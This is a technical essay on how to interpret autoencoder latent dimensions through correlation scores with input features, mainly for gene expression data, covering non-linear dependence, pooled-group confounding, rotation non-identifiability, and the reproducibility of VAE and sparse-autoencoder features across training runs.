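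The best-known opposing principle is the sensitivity axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues, as Haufe and colleagues report in the same paper. If two inputs differ in a single feature and the model gives different outputs, that feature must have a nonzero score. If the model's function does not depend on a feature, that feature must have a score of zero. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, similarly require a measure of reliance to be zero exactly when the output does not depend on the concept.

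The principles conflict in the three-feature example. The table below uses the linear encoder $z = x_1 - x_2$. The second row gives the average squared change in $z$ when one feature's values are shuffled, and the last row gives each filter weight multiplied by the covariance.

| Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Shuffling | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
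| Weight times covariance | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The sensitivity axiom and the statistical association property conflict on $x_2$ but are compatible on $x_3$. For $x_3$, the second part of the axiom requires a score of zero, and the statistical association property allows it. The product in the last row satisfies both for $x_3$, and its entries add up to the variance of $z$, because $w^\top \Sigma w = \operatorname{Var}(z)$. Editing $x_2$ alone changes $z$, so the first part of the axiom requires a nonzero score for $x_2$, but the statistical association property requires a score of zero because $x_2$ is independent of $z$.

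The two sides mean different things by a change in $x_2$. If someone edits that one number in a data file, $z$ changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. If the laboratory's processing changes, $d$ changes, $x_1$ and $x_2$ move together, and $z$ stays the same. Haufe and colleagues mean the second kind of change when they describe the output of a similar model as invariant to its suppressor, and they question whether it makes sense to say that the model "uses" the feature. That is a fair point for a question about the world. But a developer who wants to delete unused inputs has to know that the encoder stops working without $x_2$, which the gradient shows and the correlation does not.

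Many of the usual tests of attributions remove a feature and check whether the model gets worse. Removing a suppressor makes the model worse, so these tests favour methods that give suppressors high scores. Wilming and colleagues consider this a flaw in the tests. More accurately, the tests are a sound way to find out which features a model uses, but not which features are related to the result.

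Fel and colleagues combine the two ideas. They first estimate the direction in which a network's internal activations move when a concept changes, by subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it. This direction is a pattern, and training a classifier to detect the concept could give a different one, for the same reason that a filter differs from a pattern. They then measure how much the output changes along the estimated direction.

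In the three-feature encoder, the disturbance moves the features along $(1, 1, 0)$. The product of this direction with the filter $(1, -1, 0)$ is zero, so the encoder does not rely on the disturbance even though it uses $x_2$. The signal moves the features along $(1, 0, 1)$, and the product is 1. But the calculation requires the direction of each underlying quantity, and finding that direction requires samples where the quantity is known to differ. An analyst trying to name an unlabelled latent dimension usually has no such samples.

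## Theory: dependence that a correlation coefficient misses

A Pearson coefficient describes how closely two variables follow a straight line. Its square is the share of the latent dimension's variance that a best-fit line on the feature explains. If the relationship is a curve, holds only in rare samples or depends on a second feature, the coefficient can be low even though the feature is one of the inputs that exactly determine the latent value. The coefficient can also be high merely because a cohort mixes groups of patients with different averages.

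### The shape of the relationship

Let $x$ be a feature with a standard normal distribution, and suppose the encoder computes $z$ from $x$ alone, without noise. The correlation between $x$ and $z$ still depends on the function the encoder computes.

| Encoder | Covariance of $x$ and $z$ | Variance of $z$ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z = x^2$ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| $z = x^3$ | 3 | 15 | 0.77 |
| $z = \max(0, x)$ | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
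| $z = 1$ for the top 1% of $x$, otherwise 0 | 0.027 | 0.0099 | 0.27 |

For $z = x^2$, the latent value rises with $x$ on one side of zero and falls on the other, so the two halves cancel. Two ReLU neurons are enough to produce a similar effect, since $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$ is the absolute value of $x$, which also has zero correlation with $x$. The cancellation requires samples on both sides of the turning point. If the mean of $x$ were 2 instead of 0, the correlation between $x$ and $x^2$ would be 0.94. The same encoder can therefore give a gene a score near zero in one cohort and near one in another.

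The unit that switches on for the top 1% has a low score for a different reason. For any latent dimension that is either on or off, and on in a fraction $p$ of the samples,

$$\operatorname{corr}(x, z) = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{on}} - \bar{x}_{\text{off}}}{\sigma_x}\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

In the example, the average of $x$ differs by a large amount between the two states, 2.69 standard deviations, but the square root is only 0.0995. No normally distributed feature can have a correlation above 0.27 with a unit that is on 1% of the time, and at 0.1% the maximum is 0.11. An analyst who ignored scores below 0.3 would leave every such dimension unnamed. This matters most for sparse autoencoders, whose latent dimensions are zero for most samples. The square root is the same for all features within one dimension, so it does not affect their ranking, but comparing correlations between dimensions with different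 activation rates is unreliable.

Interactions can also disappear. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent with mean zero and $z = x_1x_2$, then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(x_1, z) = \mathbb{E}[x_1^2]\,\mathbb{E}[x_2] = 0,$$

and the same holds for $x_2$. Here too the zero depends on the means. With means of 2 and variances of 1, both correlations are 0.67. That is close to the 0.71 that each feature would have with the sum $x_1 + x_2$, so the scores would pick out the right features without showing that the encoder multiplies them.

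### Pooled groups

Now suppose a cohort consists of two equally large groups. In one group, both $x$ and $z$ have a mean of 1, and in the other both have a mean of −1. Within each group they vary independently with variance 1. The covariance across the whole cohort has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(x,z) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Cov}(x,z \mid \text{group})]}_{0} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}(\mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{group}],\, \mathbb{E}[z \mid \text{group}])}_{1}.$$

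Each variable has a total variance of 2, so the overall correlation is 0.5, although it is 0 within each group. If the correlation within each group were −0.5, the overall correlation would be 0.25, which has the wrong sign for both patient groups. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Cancer cohorts often have this structure. LaCoGSEA's largest dataset contains several molecular subtypes of breast cancer, and its lung dataset combines two kinds of lung cancer. Zheng and Bryson acknowledge that their method finds the dominant sources of variation in a dataset, which in these cohorts may well be the differences between subtypes. A latent dimension that separates subtypes will correlate with every gene whose average differs between them, including genes that are unrelated to it within each subtype. The score is correct for the whole cohort, but it doesn't justify Zheng and Bryson's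 claim that the correlations capture "intrinsic co-regulation patterns", because differences between subtype averages can produce the same score without any co-regulation within a subtype.

Asiaee, Bombina and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent correlations mislead transcriptomic network inference in bulk and single-cell data*, measured how often pooling cancer types gives a misleading correlation. They correlated genes with microRNAs, short RNA molecules that reduce the activity of genes, across 8,890 tumours from 31 types of cancer. Among highly variable pairs with a pooled correlation of at least 0.2 in absolute value, 13.3% had the opposite sign in most cancer types. One pair had a pooled correlation of 0.40 but a negative correlation in 22 of the 31 types. After they subtracted each type's averages from both variables, the pooled correlation fell to −0.11.

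Reversals were less common within breast cancer. Asiaee and colleagues found them in 5.5% of pairs when they divided the tumours by molecular subtype, and in 0.35% when they divided them by hormone and HER2 receptor status. These rates exclude correlations that only shrink towards zero, and they describe pairs of RNA measurements, not genes paired with latent dimensions. I would be reluctant to assume that the rates are as low for latent dimensions, because the distortion grows with the difference between group averages, and an encoder may produce a dimension that separates the groups especially well.

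Differences between laboratories can have the same effect as differences between diseases. *CoRegNet* reports two pairs of genes whose pooled correlations were about 0.62, although the genes in each pair were negatively related in every separate comparison. It suggests uncorrected batch effects between studies as one explanation.

### Has the encoder already straightened the data?

Zheng and Bryson argue that Pearson correlation is appropriate once the encoder's nonlinear transformations have unfolded the structure of the data, but unfolding a curve doesn't make the features linear in the new coordinate. Suppose every sample lies on a parabola, with $x_1 = t$ and $x_2 = t^2 - 1$, where $t$ is standard normal. A nonlinear decoder can rebuild both features exactly from the one-dimensional code $z = t$, the position along the curve. Yet $z$ has a correlation of 1 with $x_1$ and 0 with $x_2$.

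If every reconstructed feature were a linear function of $d$ latent dimensions, all the reconstructions would lie in a flat $d$-dimensional space, and PCA already finds the flat space with the lowest squared error. So if an autoencoder reconstructs the same data with lower squared error than PCA does with the same number of dimensions, at least some of its reconstructed features must be nonlinear functions of the latent dimensions. Outperforming PCA is therefore evidence against the linearity that the argument depends on, although the departure from linearity may be small.

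Reconstruction error also does not determine the scale of each latent dimension. If an encoder output $t^3$ instead of $t$, a decoder could take the cube root first and reconstruct the parabola equally well, but the latent dimension's correlation with $x_1$ would fall from 1 to 0.77.

The argument would hold if the decoder were linear, the latent dimensions were uncorrelated with each other, and the residuals were uncorrelated with the code. Each correlation would then equal the decoder weight times $\sigma_{z_k}/\sigma_{x_j}$, whatever the distribution of the codes. A weaker result covers only the sign of the correlation, which cannot be negative if the latent dimensions are independent, the residuals are uncorrelated with them, and the gene's reconstructed value never falls as $z_k$ rises. For Gaussian codes, Stein's lemma relates the correlation to the decoder's average slope, which can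 be zero when the relationship is U-shaped.

*Comparison of co-expression measures* (Song, Langfelder and Horvath, 2012) compared Pearson correlation with mutual information in eight gene expression datasets and found that the two agreed closely, because most pairs of genes had linear or monotonic relationships. If latent dimensions relate to genes in the same way, Pearson correlation misses little of the dependence. However, the case for using a nonlinear autoencoder is weaker when the data are more linear. To check whether correlation misses much, an analyst can predict each gene's expression from the latent dimension with a straight line and with a smooth curve, then compare the errors on held-out samples.

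### Other measures of dependence

Several coefficients can replace Pearson's. The table compares two of them with Pearson's. The comparison is for unlimited data, and ties in Spearman's coefficient get average ranks.

| Relationship | Pearson | Spearman | Chatterjee, from $x$ to $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z = x^2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $z = x^3$ | 0.77 | 1 | 1 |
| $z = \max(0, x)$ | 0.86 | 0.94 | 1 |
| On for the top 1% of $x$ | 0.27 | 0.17 | 1 |
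| Product with an independent normal feature | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Two pooled groups | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.18 |

Spearman's rank correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. It keeps the sign, takes little compute and reaches 1 for any strictly increasing function, so it is a good replacement for Pearson's when a latent dimension has a distorted scale. In *Variational autoencoding of gene landscapes during mouse CNS development uncovers layered roles*, Mora, Rakar and colleagues (2022) used it to relate a variational autoencoder's latent dimensions to summaries of its inputs, and found a coefficient of −0.93 between one dimension and a chemical mark that represses genes. But it misses U shapes and centred products, and is even lower than Pearson's for the rare unit. It also doesn't help with pooled groups, where Asiaee and colleagues found essentially the same rate of reversals with either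 coefficient.

To compute distance correlation, one builds a matrix for each variable containing the absolute difference between every two samples. One then subtracts the row and column averages from each matrix and adds back its overall average. The coefficient is the square root of the correlation between the two resulting matrices. Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007), in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*, proved that if the variables have finite means, the population value is zero only when they are independent. The population value is therefore positive for all six relationships in the table.

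In their simulations, the test gained power with more samples when one set of variables was the other multiplied by independent noise, while rank tests did not. On normal data with linear relationships, it was nearly as powerful as the best classical test, so it needed few extra samples despite being more general. It takes more computation, because the number of differences grows with the square of the sample size.

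Distance correlation has no sign, which is a problem for LaCoGSEA because it runs GSEA on a list with positively correlated genes at one end and negatively correlated genes at the other. *Robust gene coexpression networks using signed distance correlation* (Pardo-Diaz, Bozhilova and colleagues, 2021) gives distance correlation the sign of the Pearson correlation. The resulting gene networks were more stable than those built with Pearson correlation and agreed better with known protein interactions. But for a U-shaped relationship, the Pearson coefficient is close to zero and its sign depends on chance, so a gene with a strong distance correlation could land at either end of the list.

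Mutual information measures how far the joint distribution is from what independence would imply:

$$I(x;z) = \iint p(x,z)\,\log\frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)}\,dx\,dz.$$

Mutual information is also zero only under independence, and it is positive for all six relationships. It is never negative, so it does not show whether $z$ rises or falls with $x$. Its size is harder to interpret than that of a correlation. It is infinite for $z = x^2$ or $z = x^3$ without noise, but only 0.056 nats for the rare unit, because a unit that is almost always off carries little information. It is also difficult to estimate from samples. *Estimating Mutual Information* (Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, 2004) uses the distances from each sample to its $k$ nearest neighbours, with a systematic error that typically depends on $k/N$ for $N$ samples. Small values of $k$ reduce this error but make the estimate noisier.

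Chatterjee (2019), in *A new coefficient of correlation*, proposed a simpler calculation. Sort the samples by $x$, rank them by $z$, and add up the absolute differences in rank between neighbouring samples. If this total is $D$ and there are no ties, the coefficient for $n$ samples is

$$\xi_n(x,z) = 1 - \frac{3D}{n^2-1}.$$

If $z$ is a function of $x$, samples with similar $x$ usually have similar $z$, so the differences in rank are small. With enough data, the coefficient approaches 1 if $x$ determines $z$ and 0 if they are independent. Its value depends on the direction. For $z = x^2$, it is 1 from $x$ to $z$ but 0.25 from $z$ to $x$, because $x$ and $-x$ give the same $z$. An analyst can therefore study separately how well a gene predicts the code and how well the code predicts the gene.

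Chatterjee tested the coefficient on 4,381 yeast genes measured at 23 time points. It selected 215 genes that none of the competing tests found, most of which rose and fell repeatedly with the cell cycle. A latent dimension that tracked time in such an experiment could have low Pearson scores with these genes. Chatterjee's test is also faster, taking 0.011 seconds on 10,000 samples without shuffling, compared with 89 seconds for a distance correlation test with 200 random shuffles. At those speeds, testing the million or so gene–dimension pairs in LaCoGSEA's largest dataset would take about three hours with Chatterjee's test and almost three years with distance correlation.

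Chatterjee's coefficient has low sensitivity to weak relationships. *On the power of Chatterjee rank correlation* (2020) proves that older rank-based tests of independence can detect certain weak dependencies with fewer samples. *Exact Detection Thresholds and Minimax Optimality of Chatterjee's Correlation Coefficient* (2021) shows that the weakest relationship the coefficient can detect has a strength proportional to $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of samples. Detecting a relationship half as strong therefore takes about 16 times as many samples, compared with four times as many at the more usual rate of $n^{-1/2}$. For example, the coefficient's value of 0.08 for the product of two normal features is hard to distinguish from chance with 100 samples, because its standard deviation under independence is then about 0.06. The coefficient also doesn't indicate the direction of a relationship,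 so it cannot produce the two-ended list that LaCoGSEA requires.

None of these measures can detect certain interactions between features. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and each equals 1 or −1 with equal probability. A latent dimension equal to their product is independent of either feature alone, so any score computed from that dimension and one feature will be zero, however many samples there are.

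### Plots and within-group scores

Pearson or Spearman correlation remains the practical choice for a signed gene list. An unsigned coefficient is useful as a second column, because a gene with a high value there and a Pearson score near zero may have a U-shaped relationship. Scatter plots of these genes and of the highest-ranked ones can show bends, thresholds and outliers that a single coefficient does not show. For a rarely active dimension, comparing the feature's average in active and inactive samples is more informative than the size of the correlation.

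Colouring the points by subtype, tissue or laboratory shows whether a trend exists within the groups or only between them. The analyst can then compute the correlation within each group, or subtract the group averages from both variables and correlate the remainders. In the two-group example, either calculation gives 0. Asiaee and colleagues recommend reporting the pooled coefficient alongside the within-group ones and their sample sizes, since small groups give noisy estimates. A dimension whose correlations vanish within subtypes may still be a good marker of subtype, and the analyst should name it as one.

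The choice of groups can change the correlation within them. In blood cells, Asiaee and colleagues found a pooled correlation of 0.92 between a surface protein and the RNA of another gene. After they subtracted group averages, the correlation was −0.03 with groups based on RNA and 0.50 with groups based on surface proteins. Clustering the latent codes is a poor way to form groups because it restricts the variation of $z$ within each group, which tends to lower the correlations. Labels from outside the model, such as a pathologist's diagnosis, avoid this problem.

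## Theory: why a single latent dimension may have no fixed meaning

Two autoencoders can reconstruct every sample identically and still give the same gene different association scores. Let $h$ be any invertible function that turns one code into another of the same length. Replace the encoder $f$ with $h \circ f$, which computes the old code and then applies $h$. Replace the decoder $g$ with $g \circ h^{-1}$, which undoes $h$ before decoding. The new pair gives

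$$g\big(h^{-1}(h(f(x)))\big) = g(f(x)).$$

Both pairs produce the same reconstructions, so reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer either. But the latent values differ, and their correlations with the features usually do too. Replacing the code $t$ with $t^3$, as in the parabola example, is a mild case because it distorts a single dimension. A function that mixes dimensions can change which genes appear to belong together.

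### A rotation that changes every score

Suppose a code has two uncorrelated latent dimensions with variance 1. Gene A has a correlation of 0.8 with $z_1$ and 0 with $z_2$, and gene B has the reverse. Now turn the code by 45 degrees:

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The new dimensions are also uncorrelated and have variance 1. Each nonzero score is now $0.8/\sqrt{2} = 0.57$ in size.

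| Gene | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_1'$ | $z_2'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| B | 0 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

An analyst using the first code would name one dimension after each gene. With the second code, the analyst would report one dimension in which A and B rise together and another in which they move in opposite directions. If A marks cell division and B marks immune activity, the dimension in which both rise looks like a shared programme, even though the two genes are uncorrelated under both codes. The correlations between genes and dimensions are correct for each code.

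### Summaries that survive a rotation

Some combinations of the scores stay the same. Standardise the features, and write $\rho_j$ for the vector of feature $j$'s correlations with all the latent dimensions. The latent dimensions must be whitened, meaning uncorrelated and with variance 1. A rotation $R$ satisfies $R^\top R = I$ and turns $z$ into $Rz$ and $\rho_j$ into $R\rho_j$, so

$$\|R\rho_j\|^2 = \rho_j^\top R^\top R\,\rho_j = \|\rho_j\|^2, \qquad (R\rho_j)^\top (Rz) = \rho_j^\top z.$$

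The first quantity, the sum of the feature's squared scores, is the share of the feature's variance that a linear regression on the whole code explains. For gene A it is 0.64 before the rotation and $0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64$ after it. The second quantity, $\sum_k \rho_{jk}z_k$, is the regression's prediction for one sample. For a sample with $z = (1, 2)$ before the rotation, the prediction for gene A is 0.8 with either code. Rotations also preserve the distances between samples, so a clustering based on those distances doesn't change.

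Even if the latent dimensions are not whitened, regressing each feature on the whole code gives the same predictions after any invertible linear change to the code. A nonlinear $h$ can change the predictions, as replacing $t$ with $t^3$ does in the parabola example.

LaCoGSEA has a summary that adds over dimensions. To measure the activity of pathway $p$ in sample $i$, Zheng and Bryson compute

$$A_{ip} = \sum_k z_{ik}W_{kp},$$

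where $W_{kp}$ is the pathway's normalised enrichment score in dimension $k$. If $W_{kp}$ were the average correlation of the pathway's genes with dimension $k$, and the code were whitened, $A_{ip}$ would be an average of the regression predictions above and would not change under rotation. Enrichment scores behave differently. They depend on where the pathway's genes fall in the sorted list, and multiplying every correlation in the list by the same positive number leaves them unchanged.

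For example, suppose all the genes of one pathway have scores of 0.8 and 0 on two whitened dimensions, while all other genes score close to 0 on both. Let the pathway's enrichment score be $c$ for the first dimension and, for simplicity, 0 for the second. The activity score is then $c z_1$. Rotating the dimensions by 20 degrees changes the pathway genes' scores to 0.75 and −0.27. These genes are still at the top of the first list but are now at the bottom of the second, so the enrichment scores are about $c$ and $-c$. The new activity score, $c(z_1' - z_2')$, has a correlation of 0.91 with the old one. If the weights were average correlations instead of enrichment scores, the activity score would be $0.8z_1$ both before and after the rotation.

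The formula also uses the raw latent values, and LaCoGSEA does not scale the dimensions to equal variance. If one dimension's values were ten times larger, its correlations and enrichment scores would stay the same, but it would contribute ten times as much to every activity score. Summing over dimensions probably makes the activity score more stable than the name of any single dimension, but the score is not invariant.

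### What narrows the choice

A network cannot compute every possible $h$, and the other terms in the training loss, such as weight penalties, may favour some codes over others. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) consider linear autoencoders whose decoder uses the transpose of the encoder matrix $W$. The best solution fixes only the product $W^\top W$, which projects the data onto the space spanned by the leading principal components. It does not fix the axes within that space, because $(RW)^\top(RW) = W^\top W$ for any orthogonal matrix $R$.

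Penalising the sum of squared weights (weight decay) does not fix the axes either, because rotating $W$ preserves the sum. Weight decay can still influence which space a nonlinear network learns. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders with a ReLU in the decoder on word occurrences in Wikipedia text, and found that weight decay and narrow bottlenecks pushed them towards solutions similar to PCA. In the PCA solution, the squared weights sum to the number of latent dimensions, which is much less than storing every word separately would require.

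A penalty on absolute weights does depend on the axes. If two latent dimensions each have a weight of 1 on a different neuron, the penalty is 2. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives four weights of size 0.71, and the penalty rises to 2.83. LaCoGSEA uses both penalties, so its training favours some axes over others. But in a deep network the weights next to the code connect it to hidden neurons, so a dimension with few nonzero weights there may still depend on thousands of genes.

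The training procedure can also select a solution. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the training procedure of a linear autoencoder determines which invertible map the output layer has to undo, and therefore whether distances between samples agree across runs. Experiments confirmed the main predictions in the models the theory describes, but several predictions failed for trained networks outside its assumptions, so it is unclear how far the result applies to deep autoencoders.

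In a VAE, the usual target distribution does not determine the axes, because rotating independent standard Gaussians leaves their distribution unchanged. The encoder's noise can determine them, because one standard deviation per dimension only allows noise that is independent across dimensions. Suppose the noise variances for a sample are 0.1 and 0.5. After a 45-degree rotation, both variances are 0.3 and the noise in the two dimensions has a correlation of 0.67, which the encoder cannot represent. The rotated code would therefore have a higher training loss. If the two variances were equal, the rotation would not change the loss. Huang and Zhang credit the independent noise with making the latent dimensions almost independent, but independence alone does not determine what each dimension means.

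Sparsity penalties favour particular axes more directly. A 45-degree rotation turns the code $(3, 0)$ into $(2.12, -2.12)$, which has twice as many active dimensions and a larger sum of absolute values. The sparsity penalty in an SAE therefore favours the first code.

### Why independence is not enough

The general problem is older than VAEs. Nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent hidden sources from unknown nonlinear mixtures of them. According to *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026), Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that without further assumptions, infinitely many solutions produce independent components.

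The Darmois construction is one way to produce such components. For two genes, the first output is the cumulative probability of the first gene's value, and the second is the cumulative probability of the second gene's value given the first. Both outputs are uniformly distributed and independent. Starting with the other gene gives a different pair of independent outputs. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that the outputs may have no meaningful relation to the true sources. The construction produces independent outputs even if the sources were not independent.

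Extra information can restore identifiability. If a known variable, such as a time segment or an experimental condition, changes the distribution of the sources in sufficiently varied ways, the data determine the sources up to their order and a separate transformation of each one. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) reaches a similar result without such a variable by restricting how the sources affect the measurements, such as by assuming sparse mixing. For gene expression, a treatment or tissue label might supply the extra information, but LaCoGSEA is designed to train without labels.

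Work from 2026 extends the theory to less tidy data. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure*, study noise that depends on the hidden variables. In their example, lung cancer affects how deeply a patient inhales, and both affect many regions of a chest X-ray. They distinguish two levels of success:

$$\text{subspace: } \hat{z} = h(z), \qquad \text{component-wise: } \hat{z}_n = h_n\big(z_{\pi(n)}\big).$$

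Here $z$ contains the true hidden variables, $\hat{z}$ contains the estimates and $\pi$ reorders the dimensions. Subspace identifiability allows any smooth invertible $h$, including one that mixes all the dimensions, so it cannot justify naming each one. For component-wise identifiability, Li and colleagues must also assume that the hidden variables are independent and have sparse effects. If the noise departs too far from the assumed structure, they can only bound the error of the subspace result.

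Even component-wise identifiability does not determine Pearson correlations, because each $h_n$ can be nonlinear. Since $h_n$ is continuous and invertible, it either always increases or always decreases. It can therefore change the sign of a Spearman correlation but not its magnitude, which is another reason to report Spearman correlations.

### Agreement between runs of a variational autoencoder

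Researchers measure how much freedom remains in practice by training the same model several times and matching the dimensions across runs. In *Exploring coupled tropical Pacific variability within a Multi-branch β-Variational Autoencoder*, Wisinski, Molina and colleagues (2026) trained a 20-dimensional VAE on a 500-year climate simulation and compared 50 further runs with a reference run. For each run, they computed the absolute correlation between each of its dimensions and each reference dimension on 1,200 held-out months, then chose the one-to-one matching with the highest total.

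The reconstruction errors varied by about 1% between runs, but the matched dimensions had an average correlation of only about 0.5. Averages for individual dimensions ranged from 0.44 to 0.65. The two most reproducible dimensions were strongly related to El Niño, the largest source of variation in the region.

The matching selects high correlations, so these figures need a baseline. If every run had learned the same 20-dimensional whitened space with randomly rotated axes, a typical correlation between two dimensions would be about $1/\sqrt{20} = 0.22$, and the best matching would raise the average to a little over 0.4. Most of the observed averages are not far above this baseline.

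The baseline is much higher with fewer dimensions. If two whitened two-dimensional codes differ only by a rotation through the angle $\theta$, the better of the two possible matchings gives a correlation equal to the larger of $|\cos\theta|$ and $|\sin\theta|$, which is at least 0.71 and averages 0.90 over random angles. *One latent to fit them all* (2025) reports an average matched correlation of 0.84 across ten runs of a two-dimensional VAE trained on cosmological simulations, with every pair of runs at 0.6 or above, and describes this as robust reproducibility. Random rotations alone would give a higher average, so 0.84 is no evidence that training fixes the axes.

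*Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics* (2026) trains models of time series with labels that divide the data into regimes, and compares ten runs by the average correlation of their matched dimensions. The average was 0.81 with informative labels, 0.66 when all the data counted as one regime, and 0.60 with shuffled labels. The drop with shuffled labels supports the theoretical claim that auxiliary information narrows the choice of latent dimensions, because shuffling keeps the labels but removes their relation to the data.

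In 2019, Locatello and colleagues found that how well a VAE separates underlying factors depends heavily on the initial conditions of training. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) cites their work and reports a similar result. On dSprites, a set of simple synthetic images, a separation score for one type of VAE ranged from 0.157 to 0.471 across runs. Scores for other types varied much less, so a measurement on one architecture may not apply to another.

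### Agreement between sparse autoencoders

Researchers who study sparse autoencoders (SAEs) usually compare weight vectors. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latent dimensions each on the language model Pythia 160M. Both were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random initial weights. They matched the two SAEs' encoder vectors one to one, then did the same for the decoder vectors. They counted a latent dimension as shared if it had the same counterpart in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this rule, the SAEs shared 42% of their latent dimensions. For larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

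A cosine similarity of 0.7 is stronger evidence of agreement here than a correlation of 0.7 between two-dimensional codes. The vectors have 768 entries, and even the best match among 32,768 random vectors would usually have a similarity below 0.2, so the shared dimensions reflect real agreement between the runs. A convincing description is poor evidence that a dimension will recur, because many of the dimensions that weren't shared also had one. One of these appeared to detect abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its activity well, but its closest counterpart in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10.

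In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the language model GPT-2 and checked how often each latent dimension reappeared in the other runs. They counted a dimension as reappearing if it had a decoder similarity of at least 0.7 with any dimension in the other SAE, and did not compare encoders. On average, a dimension reappeared in about 75% of the runs. About 52% of the dimensions were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

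These SAEs kept only the 64 most active latent dimensions for each input. SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty on absolute latent values were much more stable at similar sparsity, with 81% of their dimensions stable and 0.3% unstable. However, they explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. Longer training reduced instability, but about 8% of the dimensions were still unstable after ten billion tokens (words or parts of words).

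As in the rotation example, the unstable dimensions individually changed direction between runs but together spanned similar subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a common plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, because sparsity could not determine the axes within the plane. This shows that a shared subspace is enough to cause instability, although other causes may contribute in language models.

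More data also increases agreement. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Using Paulo and Belrose's rule, they found that one type of SAE shared 2% of its dimensions with the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. At 50 million, its reconstruction quality was already close to the reference's. They also prove that the two sets of dimensions converge as the data grow, but the proof assumes identifiability, so it cannot explain why the dimensions would be unique.

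Weight vectors are only an indirect guide to association scores, which depend on the latent dimensions' activity. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latent dimensions can have identical decoder vectors and never be active together, even when both SAEs reconstruct the data perfectly. Two dimensions can also have identical activity and perpendicular decoder vectors. Dimensions that match by Gerasimov and colleagues' rule could therefore have quite different scores, so an analyst who wants to know whether the scores recur should compare the latent values or the scores themselves.

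### Selecting factors that recur

To compare the scores, Huang and Zhang trained ten VAEs, each on a different training sample from the same personality survey, so the runs differed in both data and random initial weights. They applied varimax to each run's correlations between latent means and reconstructed items. Varimax is a rotation that pushes each factor's correlations toward either large values or zero. They then computed the correlation between the rotated columns of correlations for every pair of factors.

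To find the recurring factors, they set correlations below a threshold to zero and used a clustering algorithm to group the factors by the remaining correlations. They raised the threshold until no group contained two factors from the same run, which happened at 0.90 for a 50-item survey and 0.875 for a 240-item survey. They then checked the groups by hand and called a factor stable if it appeared in all ten runs. By this definition, 7 of the 10 factors were stable for the shorter survey and 9 of the 12 for the longer one.

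The average agreement within the groups was above 0.97 in both surveys, much higher than in the climate study. The numbers are not directly comparable, because Huang and Zhang compared columns of scores after a varimax rotation, while Wisinski and colleagues compared unrotated latent values. Varimax chooses the axes by a fixed rule, so two runs that learned the same space with different axes could agree almost perfectly after rotation. The high agreement is good evidence that the runs learned similar spaces, but it doesn't show that VAE training fixes the axes.

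Recurrence also does not guarantee that a factor has a meaning. One of the seven stable factors in the shorter survey had no high correlation with any item, and Huang and Zhang labelled it X1. For each of four other factors, the ten items with the highest correlations were exactly the ten that psychologists had written to measure extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness or neuroticism.

The same procedure would work for LaCoGSEA, since each latent dimension already has a column of gene correlations. Zheng and Bryson compare datasets, methods and numbers of latent dimensions, but they don't compare the dimensions from repeated training runs. Their largest dataset would be a good place to start, because it has enough samples to train a separate model on each half and check whether a named dimension appears in both models.

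## Experiments with known underlying factors

Nobody knows the true factors behind a set of tumours, so a wrong name for a latent dimension can go unnoticed. In synthetic data, researchers choose the factors, so they can count false positives (high scores for unrelated things) and false negatives (low scores for related ones).

### Encoders built by hand

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, used synthetic data to test the scores researchers use to claim that a network has recovered the true factors. The most common is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Researchers compute it by matching latent dimensions to true factors one to one by absolute correlation, as the climate study described earlier did with a reference run, and averaging the matched correlations. Of 62 papers that Joshi and colleagues reviewed, 25 relied on MCC, nine on R² and two on DCI.

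R² comes from a regression that predicts each factor from all latent dimensions at once, scored on held-out samples. The experiments concentrate on DCI-D, the disentanglement part of DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness). DCI-D also starts with a model that predicts each factor, but then measures how much each prediction relies on each latent dimension. A score of 1 means that each latent dimension helps to predict at most one factor.

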